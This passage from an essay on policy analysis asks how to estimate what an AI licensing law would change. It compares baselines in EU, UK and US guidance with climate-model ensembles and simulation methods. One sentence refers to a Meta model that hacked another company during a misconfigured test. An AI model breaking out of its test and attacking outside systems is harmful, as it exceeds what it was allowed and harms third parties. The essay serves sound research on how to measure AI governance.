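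The Commission's rules come closest to the last row. Analysts must include relevant national, EU and global policies that will be in force when the new policy takes effect. They may also include Commission proposals that the EU's legislators have not yet adopted. If the legislators are clearly going to change a proposal substantially, the baseline should reflect the changed version. Analysts therefore have to predict political decisions, but the Commission asks them for a single scenario, whereas an academic might weight several.

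Choosing a baseline is harder for a law with an expiry date. If an evaluation has found the law ineffective, analysts can assume it will lapse, unless there are clear political commitments to continue it. If the law has proved effective, they can assume legislators will renew it, and should then usually add repeal as a separate option. Analysts will probably face this choice more often, because the Commission promised in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) to use expiry dates where appropriate. The Commission also announced a revision of the toolbox in that document, but the 2025 edition remains the guidance on baselines until the revision appears.

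### British and American rules

British officials call the baseline "business as usual". The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) stresses that this does not mean doing nothing, because companies and households will still pursue their own goals without the new policy, and public bodies will still spend their existing budgets. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are called "deadweight", and those the policy causes are called "additionality". If nine out of ten AI developers would test their systems for dangerous abilities without any law, a law requiring the tests adds only the tenth developer's tests, plus whatever it does to make the other nine more thorough or reliable.

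The UK government warns that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes intervention look too attractive, and that understating them does the opposite. It also asks officials to report each option's outcomes in absolute terms instead of setting the baseline to zero. This is useful for estimates of catastrophic risk because an effect of −3.5 points could mean a fall from 13.5% to 10% or from 4% to 0.5%, and only the second would remove most of the risk. The government also asks officials to calculate "switching values", the values of an assumption at which an option would stop being worth its cost. The 71% threshold for a strict later regime in the invented example is similar to a switching value.

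In the United States, the main guidance is Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues for federal agencies. OMB published a revised version in November 2023, but the government rescinded it in January 2025, according to Cordes (2026), who had reviewed the draft for OMB. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports regulation, confirms that the 2003 version is back in force.

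The 2003 circular defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action. Agencies should consider how markets will evolve, what other regulators will do and how far companies will comply with existing rules. It may be reasonable to assume that the future will resemble the present, but the baseline should still include the future effects of current programmes. If more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice would greatly affect the results, agencies should consider measuring costs and benefits against each.

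OMB's example is a 1998 rule on the disposal of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency compared the new rule with both a literal reading of its 1979 rule and the way it had been applying that rule just before the change. The two baselines differed a lot because the agency had relaxed its policy over the years, partly by letting landfills accept shredded car waste, and these changes had cut costs by more than $500 million a year. Enforcement of an AI law could also move away from its text. Someone assessing the law's replacement in 2035 would then have to decide whether to compare it with the old text or with what the regulator enforces.

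When a regulation restates requirements that a statute already imposes, OMB also says agencies should use a baseline from before the statute. This would matter if Congress passed a licensing statute requiring developers to obtain approval, and an agency then wrote a regulation that mostly repeated it. Compared with a world that already had the statute, the regulation would have almost no effect. With the earlier baseline, the analysis would include the effects of requiring approval.

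Agencies can have good guidance and still produce poor baselines. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that is generally sceptical of regulation, gave the baselines in analyses of 72 US rules from 2008 to 2010, when the 2003 circular applied, an average grade of 2.4 out of 5. Four analyses had an unclear baseline or none, and another 15 asserted one without evidence. These grades are old, but Dale Whittington still complained in his comments on the 2023 draft that baselines rarely receive the attention they deserve in benefit-cost analysis.

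### The baseline for the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), published with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, compared several options with a baseline in which the EU passed no law specifically about AI. The options ranged from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

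The Commission's baseline included substantial governance and changed over time. Existing laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety would continue to apply. The EU would finish revising its rules on machinery and general product safety, the proposed Digital Services Act would cover algorithms on online platforms, and companies could adopt voluntary codes. The Commission expected gaps to remain and member states to fill some of them with differing national rules, which would fragment the single market.

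Some of this can be checked, because the AI Act had no direct influence on it. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 and new regulations on machinery and product safety in 2023, much as the baseline assumed. The Act itself entered into force only in August 2024, so for more than three years Europe was living without it. During that time, in March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks. The authority used the EU's existing data protection law. (Even these years are an imperfect sample of a world without the Act, since companies and governments knew that it was coming.)

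The forecast of fragmentation is much harder to judge. Once member states expected a European law, they had less reason to write their own. If there are few conflicting national AI laws in 2026, that could mean that the Commission exaggerated the danger, or that the Act prevented it.

The biggest surprise was the rise of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and became the centre of the debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2021 proposal had no rules for these models, so the 2021 assessment could not estimate the effects of such rules. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, including the Commission's new powers to inspect the models and restrict access to them. In its 2026 *Rulebook* document, the European Commission complains that the Council has never assessed the impact of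 its own amendments and that Parliament no longer does so, which can make the analysis of a law misleading.

Events have changed the regime as well as the baseline. In 2021 the Commission estimated that by 2025 compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. But the EU has since postponed the duties for such systems. A fair test of the assessment would have to cover both how accurately it described the world without the law and whether Europe got the law it described.

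### Why "no new law" is not "no governance"

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to new Anthropic models, then lifted the restriction within weeks. Congress had passed no new statute, but the department already had powers over exports of sensitive technology. A baseline without a licensing law can therefore still include government limits on what developers release.

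The suspension was a single decision, not a governance regime, but the powers behind it are lasting and belong in the baseline. They belong even in the version of "no licensing" with federal pre-emption and no rules, because pre-emption alone would not take export controls away from the Commerce Department. The 20% risk in that version should therefore already account for occasional interventions like the suspension.

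Existing powers need to be counted in the scenario with licensing as well as in the baseline. Suppose an analyst had overlooked them, and they reduce every risk in the example by a tenth. The risk then falls from 13.5% to 12.15% without licensing and from 10% to 9% with it, so the effect of licensing is −3.15 points. If the analyst corrected only the baseline, the effect would be −2.15 points, and licensing would look about a third less useful than it is. The true reduction could be far from a tenth. One episode of a few weeks shows that officials can intervene, but not how often they would do so over 33 years, or whether they would keep a restriction in place against commercial pressure. The use of discretionary powers depends heavily on who holds office, which is one reason someone might want a licensing law as well.

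### Reference scenarios in climate research

Climate modellers call their baselines reference scenarios, and for a long time many used a world with no climate policy. In *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis* (2020), Neil Grant and three colleagues argue that such a scenario is often the wrong point of comparison now that many countries have climate policies, and that different policy questions call for different reference scenarios.

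Comparing a climate measure with a world that has no climate policy can make the measure look both more effective and more expensive than it is. For example, a hypothetical country would emit 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2040 with no climate policy, 70 million with the policies it is already likely to have, and 60 million if it added a carbon tax. The tax would save 10 million tonnes, but compared with the no-policy world it seems to save 40 million. The analyst may also attribute the cost of saving all 40 million tonnes to the tax, including the cost of wind farms that companies would have built anyway.

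Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made a related complaint in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). Many studies had presented RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as the likely result of carrying on as before. Its emissions generally require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which Hausfather and Peters considered increasingly implausible. They objected to using the scenario as a forecast, but still thought it was useful for exploring extreme risks.

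The AI equivalent is to compare licensing only with pre-emption and no rules. In the invented example, this gives an effect of −10 points instead of −3.5. The larger figure correctly compares licensing with having no specific AI rules, which may be the right comparison for someone who wants to know what AI rules as a whole achieve. A legislator deciding whether to add licensing to everything else that is likely to happen needs the smaller figure.

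### A world without warming

Researchers who study extreme weather sometimes choose a baseline that nobody could bring about. In event attribution, they estimate how likely a heatwave or flood is in the present climate and how likely it would have been without human-caused warming. They do this partly by running climate models with and without human influence, and partly by using past observations to work out how local extremes change with global temperature. Writing P₁ for the probability in the present climate and P₀ for the probability without the warming, they report

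probability ratio = P₁ / P₀

*Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast of the US and Canada in June 2021* (2022), by Sjoukje Philip, Sarah Kew and colleagues, estimates that such a heatwave has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 per year in the present climate and would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. P₀, the annual probability without that warming, is therefore at most about 1 in 150,000. The paper also finds that the heatwave was about 2°C hotter than an equally rare one would have been in the late nineteenth century.

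The temperatures were far outside the historical record, so to produce these figures the team had to make the strong assumption that the event came from the same statistical distribution as earlier heatwaves. If some unusual mechanism contributed to the heat, the 1 in 1,000 figure could be badly wrong.

This kind of attribution identifies causes but doesn't predict what would have happened under any policy a government considered, because no government in 2021 could choose a world without past emissions. The corresponding comparison for AI would be between the actual world and one in which no government had ever adopted AI rules. It might help historians decide how much difference past rules made, but Congress could not use it to estimate what licensing would add.

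### The same weather in a cooler world

In *Storylines* (2018), the climate scientist Theodore Shepherd and his colleagues favour another comparison. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an event unfolded or could unfold, and the researcher need not give it a probability. For a past heatwave, the researcher holds fixed the weather pattern, such as the area of high pressure that trapped the hot air, and asks how hot it would have been under the same pattern in a cooler world.

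Some studies hold the weather pattern fixed because scientists understand some effects of warming much better than others. They are confident that warmer air holds more moisture and that heatwaves start from a higher temperature. They are less sure how warming changes the winds and pressure systems that bring extreme weather, and natural variation can easily hide these changes. A study that estimates the total change in probability has to include both kinds of effect, so uncertainty about the winds and pressure systems can obscure an effect that is well understood.

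Basic probability shows what the storyline leaves out. Let N be the weather pattern and E the extreme heat. The probability that both occur is P(N) · P(E | N), where P(E | N) is the probability of extreme heat given the pattern. The ratio between the warmer and the cooler world is therefore

[P₁(N) / P₀(N)] × [P₁(E | N) / P₀(E | N)]

A storyline covers how warming changed the chance of extreme heat when a given weather pattern occurs, but not how warming changed the frequency of the pattern itself. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that warming made extreme heat six times as likely whenever the pattern occurred but made the pattern half as common, so that these events became three times as likely overall. Someone who knew only the storyline would overestimate the change in frequency by a factor of two, though they would still have learned something about how warming affected that heatwave.

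Investigators could study AI incidents in the same way. For the Meta model that hacked another company, they could assume the test was still misconfigured and ask whether an engineer would have cut the connection in time if a licence had required live monitoring. They could answer this from logs and interviews, without modelling world politics to 2060.

It would still supply only the second factor. Licensing might also make misconfigurations rarer, because inspectors would check test environments in advance, or more common, if developers moved their testing to countries with weaker rules. Estimating this change would require records from many developers, including records of tests in which nothing went wrong, which companies have little reason to publish. Estimating the expected effect requires both factors for every route to catastrophe that matters, including routes that no past incident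 has revealed.

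## Averaging many slightly perturbed runs of one model

An analyst with a model of AI development and politics could compare licensing with no licensing by running the model many times each way, much as climate researchers compare worlds with and without warming. The model would probably have some wrong numbers or equations, but even with a perfect model, the analyst would have to decide how to start the runs, how many to make and what their average means.

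### From one pair of runs to two averages

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution over starting states. For a model that starts in 2027, the states might differ in details that nobody knows exactly, such as how many people each developer employs to test its systems.
2. Draw a starting state, run the model to 2060 with licensing, and record the outcome Y.
3. Run the model to 2060 without licensing, from the same starting state or a new one, and record Y again.
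4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are n runs of each kind.
5. Average each set of outcomes and subtract.

In symbols,

estimated effect = (1/n) Σ_i Y_i(R) − (1/n) Σ_i Y_i(not R)

where i numbers the runs. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a catastrophe, each average is the share of runs in which it happens.

For many systems, comparing one run of the model with licensing to one run without it is not enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained why in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963). He studied equations with no random element whose solutions stay within bounds and never settle into a repeating pattern. In such a system, two states that differ imperceptibly can eventually develop into very different ones, which is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Lorenz had come across this by accident, according to the American Physical Society. To repeat part of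 a weather simulation, he typed in .506 from a printout, although the computer had stored .506127, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one.

If a model of AI politics behaves like this, the runs with and without licensing will differ in 2060 even if licensing does no good or harm, just as two runs would differ if only the date of a committee meeting changed.

A single pair of runs provides little evidence, as the invented example shows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with licensing and 13.5% without it (the baseline from the first set of weights), and that the two runs in a pair are independent. In 79% of pairs, both runs will have the same outcome, so licensing will seem to have no effect. In 12%, a catastrophe will happen only in the run without licensing. In the other 9%, it will happen only in the run with licensing, so licensing will seem to have caused it.

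### The CESM Large Ensemble

Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, describe 30 runs of one climate model up to 2100. The first run began in 1850, and the rest branched off from it in 1920. For 28 of these, the team changed the air temperatures of 1 January 1920 by random amounts of around 10⁻¹⁴ kelvin. The other one started from ocean temperatures shifted by one day. All 30 runs used the same equations and the same forcing (outside influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gases). Forcing after 2005 followed RCP8.5, the very high emissions scenario.

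Since the runs differ in nothing else, the spread among them is internal variability. The planet warms by about 5 K between 1920 and 2100 in every run, with a spread of only about 0.4 K. Regional results vary far more. Over the winters from 1979 to 2012, the East Coast of the United States warms by about 3 K in one run and cools by about 3 K in another.

The average over the 30 runs estimates the forced response, the change caused by outside influences. The weather in each run fluctuates independently of the others, so the fluctuations mostly cancel in the average. Kay and colleagues warn that the forced response is "rarely realized", because any single history also contains its own fluctuations. The real world is one such history, so it may differ from the average even if the model is perfect.

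To estimate a policy's effect, researchers need a second ensemble with different forcing. Kay and colleagues mention one then under way that used the lower emissions of the RCP4.5 scenario to find out which impacts these would avoid. The difference between the two ensembles' averages would be an expected effect in the sense used here, within that one model.

Global temperature is an easy case because the forced warming is more than ten times the spread among the runs. In the invented example, the effect of licensing is 3.5 percentage points, while the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no outcome is 30 points with licensing and 34 without. The effect is about a tenth of that spread, so the analyst would need far more than 30 runs.

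### When the choice of perturbations doesn't matter

In some systems, nearly any choice of tiny perturbations in the first step gives the same average. This helps because nobody knows the true probability distribution of the tiny differences between possible starting states. The CESM team, for example, had no physical reason to use 10⁻¹⁴ K rather than 10⁻¹³ K.

Henri Poincaré's *Calcul des probabilités* (1912) gives a classic argument for this, which philosophers call the method of arbitrary functions. Someone spins a wheel with many equal sectors, alternately red and black. The probability of red seems to depend on how hard people tend to spin it, which we don't know. Let f(θ) be the unknown probability density of the total angle θ through which the wheel turns, and let A be the largest possible angle. Poincaré assumes only that the slope of f never exceeds some number M.

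Let each sector have width ε, so that the wheel passes n = A/ε sectors at most. Across two neighbouring sectors, f can change by at most 2Mε, so the probabilities of stopping in one or the other differ by at most 2Mε². There are n/2 such pairs, and the total difference between the probabilities of red and black is therefore at most

(n/2) · 2Mε² = MAε

This bound shrinks to zero as the sectors become narrower. Suppose the density rises steadily from zero to a peak at 10 turns and falls steadily back to zero at 20. Its slope is 0.01 when angles are measured in turns. On a wheel with 40 sectors, the probabilities of red and black differ by at most 0.01 × 20 × 1/40 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. Any other density with the same limits on its slope and range would give the same bound.

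The argument needs a little information about the starting distribution, as Poincaré says. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, distinguishes two conditions. The wheel must be "microconstant", meaning that within any small range of spin speeds the same proportion leads to red. The distribution of speeds must also be roughly even over each such range. A croupier who could hit only the speeds that lead to red would violate the second condition, and red would come up more than half the time.

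When a simulation mixes fast, runs that start close together soon spread over the same possibilities in the same proportions, whatever their exact starting distribution. A spun wheel with narrow sectors behaves the same way. According to the publisher's synopsis of Engel's book on the method, at Blackwell's, the influence of the initial density "washes away with time" for many physical systems.

In the CESM ensemble, the atmosphere mixes so fast that the runs lose the memory of their initial weather within weeks. It should therefore hardly matter whether the team drew its perturbations from a flat or a bell-shaped distribution. The deep ocean, however, can keep a memory of its starting state for up to several thousand years, and all 30 runs started with essentially the same ocean state. The ensemble averages over the weather that could follow from that state, and Kay and colleagues state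 that it does not sample the variability that would come from different ocean states.

Politics and industry also have fast and slow parts. Which engineer was on duty during a test, or which senator had flu on the day of a vote, may have as little lasting effect as the weather on 1 January 1920. Chip factory ownership, one country's lead over another and a regulator's habits change slowly. An analyst who perturbs only the fast details will get an average that depends on the starting state assumed for the slow ones. There is little reason to think that 33 years is long enough for the slow parts to mix.

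### A lasting change of conditions or one more nudge

If the effects of small differences fade, an analyst should ask why the effects of a licensing law wouldn't fade too. The answer depends on a distinction Lorenz (1975) drew in *Climatic Predictability* between two kinds of prediction. Predictions of the first kind concern the order in which things happen, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. Predictions of the second kind concern how the statistics of the climate would change under different conditions. His example is the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, which one can study without predicting that the doubling will happen.

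A licensing law that remains in force is like the carbon dioxide. Each year it changes which systems developers can release, so it keeps altering the odds. Delaying one product by a week is more like Lorenz's missing decimals. The delay may change who wins the 2040 election and which companies exist in 2060, but in a fast-mixing model it would leave the probability of a catastrophe by 2060 almost unchanged, because it is about as likely to make the outcome better as worse.

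Licensing can be either, because a legislature can repeal it. Climate modellers set greenhouse gas levels from outside the model, but a model of politics includes Congress. The analyst could force licensing to stay in place in every year of every run, or could impose only its adoption in 2027 and let the simulated Congress keep, change or repeal it afterwards. The first experiment estimates the effect of having licensing for 33 years, and the second estimates the effect of adopting it. A government deciding whether to pass the law needs the second estimate, unless it can bind its successors. If the model's Congress usually repeals the law within a few years, the second effect could be close to zero even if the first is large.

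Lorenz added that people who worry about carbon dioxide mostly want to know how the next century will differ from the present, given the climate's current state. That is a prediction of the first kind, and he thought they might have to settle for one of the second. He also argued that the more predictable a climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. Slow features such as sea temperatures make the coming years predictable, but they also make those years less typical of the long run. To learn how a change of conditions affects the long-run statistics, researchers have to simulate a period longer than the slow features last.

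The year 2060 is too far ahead to predict the sequence of events, but probably too near for the effects of today's companies, treaties and rivalries to have disappeared. The average will therefore depend on the starting state in 2027 as well as on the rules, and the analyst has to get the parts of that state that change slowly right.

### Several end states

Lorenz called a system transitive if it has only one set of long-run statistics, or climate, whatever state it starts from. An intransitive system has two or more possible climates, and chance may determine which one it stays in forever. An almost intransitive system can stay in one climate for a very long time but eventually leaves it. He mentioned glacial and interglacial periods as a possible example.

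*AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G* (Romanou, Rind and colleagues, 2023) reports an ensemble of ten runs of a NASA climate model with identical forcing, under a scenario of middling emissions. After 400 simulated years, the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north, was still working in eight runs and had shut down in two. Earlier studies had produced shutdowns by adding fresh water to the ocean from outside, but this one added none. Random variation in the movement and melting of sea ice helped determine whether the circulation shut down.

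The off state may not be permanent. *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (2025) follows three runs of the same model. The circulation begins to recover around 2100 in one run and after 2200 in another. In the third, it stays weak until 2500 before eventually recovering. The model therefore looks almost intransitive rather than intransitive, though the distinction makes little difference to anyone planning for the next few centuries.

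Ten runs are also too few to estimate the odds well. Two shutdowns in ten runs give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the true probability. Full climate models take a lot of computing power, so *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) instead describes a large ensemble from a much simpler model, which represents the ocean as a few boxes. This makes the odds easier to estimate, but the simple model may not have the right mechanisms.

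AI governance could have several end states too. A country that builds a strong regulator early might keep it for decades, because staff, courts and companies adapt to it. If a few developers become rich and powerful before any regulator exists, the country might never manage to create one. Lock-in means reaching a state that is very hard to leave. In EleutherAI's 2026 ensemble of simulated AI futures, which varies the model's parameters and not only its starting state, every path to a good outcome looks almost the same as some path to a bad one.

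The argument about the wheel fails when there is lock-in. If someone pushes a two-sector wheel so gently that it makes less than one turn, the result depends entirely on the push, and Poincaré's bound is too large to be useful. Similarly, if early events send a simulated country into one of two lasting states, the average depends on how many starting states lead to each one.

Small perturbations can then produce a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the first set of weights in the invented example is correct, so the baseline risk is 13.5%. Suppose also that politics in 2027 largely determines which version of "no licensing" follows, but the analyst perturbs only technical details. Every run without licensing might then end up with continued voluntary commitments, where the risk is 15%. With 100,000 runs of each kind, the analyst would report an effect of about −5 points, with a 95% confidence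 interval from roughly −5.3 to −4.7. The correct effect, −3.5 points, is far outside that interval. If all the runs had ended in the later, stricter regime, the analyst would have reported +2 points just as confidently.

The remedy is to start separate ensembles from different slow states, such as different majorities in Congress, and report each result before combining them. Combining them requires weights on the starting states, which is the problem of choosing p(k) again, but readers can at least see the weights.

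Past variability is a poor guide to whether this problem exists. Kay and colleagues found that the spread of 34-year winter temperature trends was about the same in 1850, the recent past and the near future. But *Wide range of possible trajectories of North Atlantic climate* describes a newer ensemble in which the spread of sea surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic more than doubles by the middle of this century. The runs follow distinct paths because the sinking of dense water differs between them from 2030, so a study of the runs before then would have missed most of that spread.

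### A mean that no run resembles

In the NASA ensemble, the average circulation is noticeably weaker than usual but still working, and none of the ten runs ends in that state. A city that prepared for the average would prepare too much for the eight cases in which the current survives and too little for the other two.

The 13.5% baseline has a similar defect, because none of the four versions of "no licensing" has that risk. It is still the right figure for calculating the expected effect, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a description of the world without licensing or designs the licensing regime to suit that average world.

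A more serious error is to average the causes before working out their consequences. Suppose a regulator can safely handle 60 dangerous systems a year, and that there are none in half the runs and 100 in the other half. The regulator could handle the average of 50, but it fails in half the runs. The procedure avoids this error by recording each run's final outcome before averaging. People still make the error when they feed one model's average output into another, for example by giving a model of accidents the average number of AI systems from a model of the industry.

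### How many runs it takes

Lorenz noted in 1975 that if researchers take small samples from two ensembles, the difference between the sample averages may be very different from the true difference. In the invented example, with 30 runs of each kind, about three would end in catastrophe with licensing and four without. But in roughly a quarter of such experiments, more runs would end in catastrophe with licensing than without, and the analyst would get the sign of the effect wrong.

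A standard formula gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference between two probabilities:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₁ is the risk with licensing, p₀ the risk without it, and n the number of runs in each set. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it has the assumed size. For 10% and 13.5%,

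n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1168) / 0.035² ≈ 1,320

so the analyst needs about 2,640 runs in total. The number depends mostly on the size of the effect, because the difference is squared in the denominator. With the second set of weights, licensing raised the risk by only 0.55 points, from 9.45% to 10%. Detecting that would take more than 45,000 runs of each kind.

Rare disasters are even harder to estimate. A catastrophe with a 1% probability in each run has a 74% chance of not occurring in any of 30 runs. Suppose both risks in the example were a hundred times smaller, 0.1% with licensing and 0.135% without. Licensing would still remove about a quarter of the risk, but the analyst would need about 150,000 runs of each kind to detect this. Kay and colleagues found a milder form of this problem for heatwaves. The projected increases over the early twenty-first century were statistically significant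 nearly everywhere with all 30 runs, but in far fewer places with a single run.

For a simple model on a modern computer, 150,000 runs may take an afternoon. Each run of the CESM ensemble took about three weeks.

### Giving both worlds the same luck

The analyst can reduce the number of runs needed by making them in pairs, one with licensing and one without, and using the same random numbers in both. If an election in 2032 is a coin toss, the coin lands the same way in each. Statisticians call this the method of common random numbers. If the two outcomes in a pair tend to rise and fall together, subtracting one from the other removes much of the noise.

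The variance of the estimated effect is then

Var = (s₁² + s₀² − 2ρ s₁ s₀) / n

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome with and without licensing, ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair, and n is the number of pairs. When ρ is zero, pairing makes no difference. In the invented example s₁ is 0.3 and s₀ is about 0.342. With ρ = 0.8, the top of the fraction falls from 0.2068 to 0.0427, and about 270 pairs are enough for the same 80% power.

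| Correlation ρ | Pairs in which only the run without licensing has a catastrophe | Pairs in which only the run with licensing has one | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.15% | 8.65% | about 1,320 |
| 0.4 | 8.05% | 4.55% | about 800 |
| 0.8 | 3.95% | 0.45% | about 270 |

A correlation of 0.8 is close to the largest possible value for these two risks, about 0.84. At that maximum, a catastrophe would happen with licensing only if one also happened without it. So an analyst who counts on 270 pairs is assuming that licensing almost never causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have occurred. Critics who expect licensing to push development into less secure countries would dispute that.

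Using the same random numbers is harder than it sounds. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains the difficulty for agent-based models of disease, which simulate many individuals who follow rules and affect one another. Most such models take all their random numbers from a single list, which the computer generates from a starting number called a seed. Two simulations with the same seed have the same list, but as soon as one uses a number that the other doesn't, they use every later number for different purposes.

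In a simulation with licensing, for example, an inspector might visit a developer, and the model would use one random number to determine whether the inspector finds a fault. The simulation without licensing has no inspector, so it uses that number for the next scheduled event, perhaps an election. From then on, the two simulations use different random numbers for the same events, even though they share a seed.

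Klein and colleagues solve this by giving every type of decision its own list of random numbers and fixing which part of the list applies at each time step. Each simulated person also has a fixed place in the list, so the same person gets the same number in both simulations. They tested the method on a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth, with 100,000 simulated people and 250 pairs of simulations. When the programme reached 10% of women, the old method needed about 38 times as many simulations as the new one to estimate the deaths averted with the same precision. At 90% coverage, where the programme changes many more lives, it needed about three times as many.

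That first example had births and deaths but no infection. In another, the team simulated HIV and compared ending a male circumcision programme in 2020 with continuing it for five more years. In this model, preventing one infection changes what happens to other people. Pairing gave a 24-fold saving in the runs needed to estimate infections averted after 5 years, but the saving fell to 2.3-fold after 20 years and 1.4-fold after 50. By then the programme had affected most of the simulated population, and the paired worlds really were different.

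If savings for AI policy were similar, the saving at a 33-year horizon would fall between the last two figures, and the analyst would need about 570 to 940 pairs instead of 1,320. Nobody has shown that they would be similar, and a model in which companies, voters and governments constantly react to one another could easily produce smaller savings.

Better programming can correct mismatched random numbers, but it can't stop paired runs of a chaotic model from diverging. Even a tiny policy effect soon changes the rest of the simulation, just as a perturbation of 10⁻¹⁴ K gave each CESM run its own weather within weeks. If the model mixes quickly, the average is insensitive to the choice of perturbations, but the pairs lose the correlation that makes pairing useful. If the model has a long memory, the pairs stay correlated, but the analyst has to describe the starting state accurately.

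Pairing also seems to show how often licensing prevents a catastrophe and how often it causes one, which nobody can observe in the real world. The table gives both numbers for each correlation, but they depend on which random events the programmer chose to match. One programmer might match elections by date and another by order, and the two methods would pair different elections if licensing led to an early one. With enough runs, both programmers would get risks of 10% and 13.5%, but they could disagree about how many catastrophes licensing had caused.

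## Varying parameters and combining models

An analyst who varies only a model's starting state assumes that its parameters and equations are correct. Varying the parameters too shows how much the result depends on them, and comparing several models shows how much it depends on the equations. Climate scientists have done both on a large scale. Epidemiologists combined models during the COVID-19 pandemic and could check the results within months.

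### Climateprediction.net

A perturbed-parameter ensemble is a set of runs of one model, each with different plausible parameter values. *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases* (Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, 2005) reports on 2,578 runs from climateprediction.net, a project that used volunteers' home computers. According to the website openDemocracy, the largest previous ensemble with a complex climate model had 53 runs.

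A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes hundreds of kilometres wide. Clouds are much smaller, so the model represents them with simplified formulas that contain uncertain parameters. The team varied six of these, including the speed at which ice falls and the entrainment coefficient, which controls how much surrounding air mixes into rising air. Five could each take three values and the sixth could take two, which allows 3⁵ × 2 = 486 combinations. Experts had judged all the values plausible.

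The team ran many of the combinations from several starting states to average out internal variability. Each run simulated 45 years: 15 to calibrate the ocean, 15 as a control and 15 with doubled carbon dioxide. The team used these runs to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide. They discarded unstable runs and six versions of the model that cooled because of its simplified ocean.

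The remaining 408 versions had sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5 K. Most were close to the original model's 3.4 K, but 4.2% were above 8 K. Stainforth and colleagues declined to give a probability that the real climate is that sensitive, because the share of versions above 8 K depends on which parameters they chose to vary. Leaving out the versions that changed the entrainment coefficient lowered the share to zero, and leaving out those that changed the threshold at which cloud water turns to rain raised it to 4.9%.

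Comparing each version with present-day observations of temperature, pressure, rainfall and heat flows did not help much either, because even the highly sensitive versions matched them about as well as other leading climate models did.

### Two uncertain numbers in the licensing example

A crude model of licensing, with invented numbers, has the same problem. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without licensing is 13.5%. Licensing removes a share d of the risk from AI development that stays in the country, but a share m of development moves abroad, where it is twice as risky as it would have been at home without licensing. The effect of licensing, in percentage points, is then

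13.5 × [(1 − m)(1 − d) + 2m − 1]

With d = 0.4 and m = 0.1, the effect is −3.5 points, the same as with the first set of weights. The table shows the effect for different values of d and m.

| Share of risk removed at home (d) | Nobody moves (m = 0) | 10% moves (m = 0.1) | 30% moves (m = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.7 | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| 0.4 | −5.4 | −3.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.6 | −8.1 | −5.9 | −1.6 |

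Licensing lowers the risk in seven of the nine cells, but that does not make it 78% likely to help, because the share depends on which columns the analyst includes. Leaving out the last column would raise the share to 100%, and adding a column for m = 0.5 would lower it to seven in twelve. To get a probability, the analyst has to judge how likely each cell is, which takes the same kind of judgement as weighting the versions of "no licensing".

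The table is more useful for showing what the answer depends on. If d is 0.4, licensing lowers the risk as long as less than about 29% of development moves abroad. An analyst with a limited budget might therefore learn more from studying where AI companies would go than from refining the estimate of how well inspectors work.

Varying both numbers together also matters because their separate effects don't add up exactly to their joint effect. Starting from −3.5, lowering d to 0.2 alone adds 2.4 points, and raising m to 0.3 alone adds 3.8. Adding both changes gives +2.7, but the table shows +2.2 when both numbers change. The gap is small here, but in the climate experiment such sums systematically underestimated sensitivity, and more than a fifth of them missed the simulated value by over two standard errors.

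### Combining different models

Analysts need models with different equations to include mechanisms that one model lacks, such as a treaty. A multi-model ensemble is a set of runs from several such models under the same assumptions. The best-known example is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which climate research centres around the world run the same experiments on their own models.

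The climate scientist Reto Knutti and others call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity". Its members are the models that happen to exist and whose owners agreed to take part. They aren't a random sample of all reasonable climate models, so if 18 out of 20 agree on a result, that doesn't mean the result is 90% likely.

The models are also related to one another, because research centres borrow code, read the same papers and tune their models to the same observations. In 2013 Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman drew a family tree of climate models by comparing their output, and models that shared code appeared close together even when they came from different institutions. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that agreement among models does not by itself justify much more confidence in what they agree on. It would if we had reason to think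 that the ensemble covered the plausible possibilities, or that at least one of its members was right about the question. Models that all leave out the same mechanism can agree on a wrong result.

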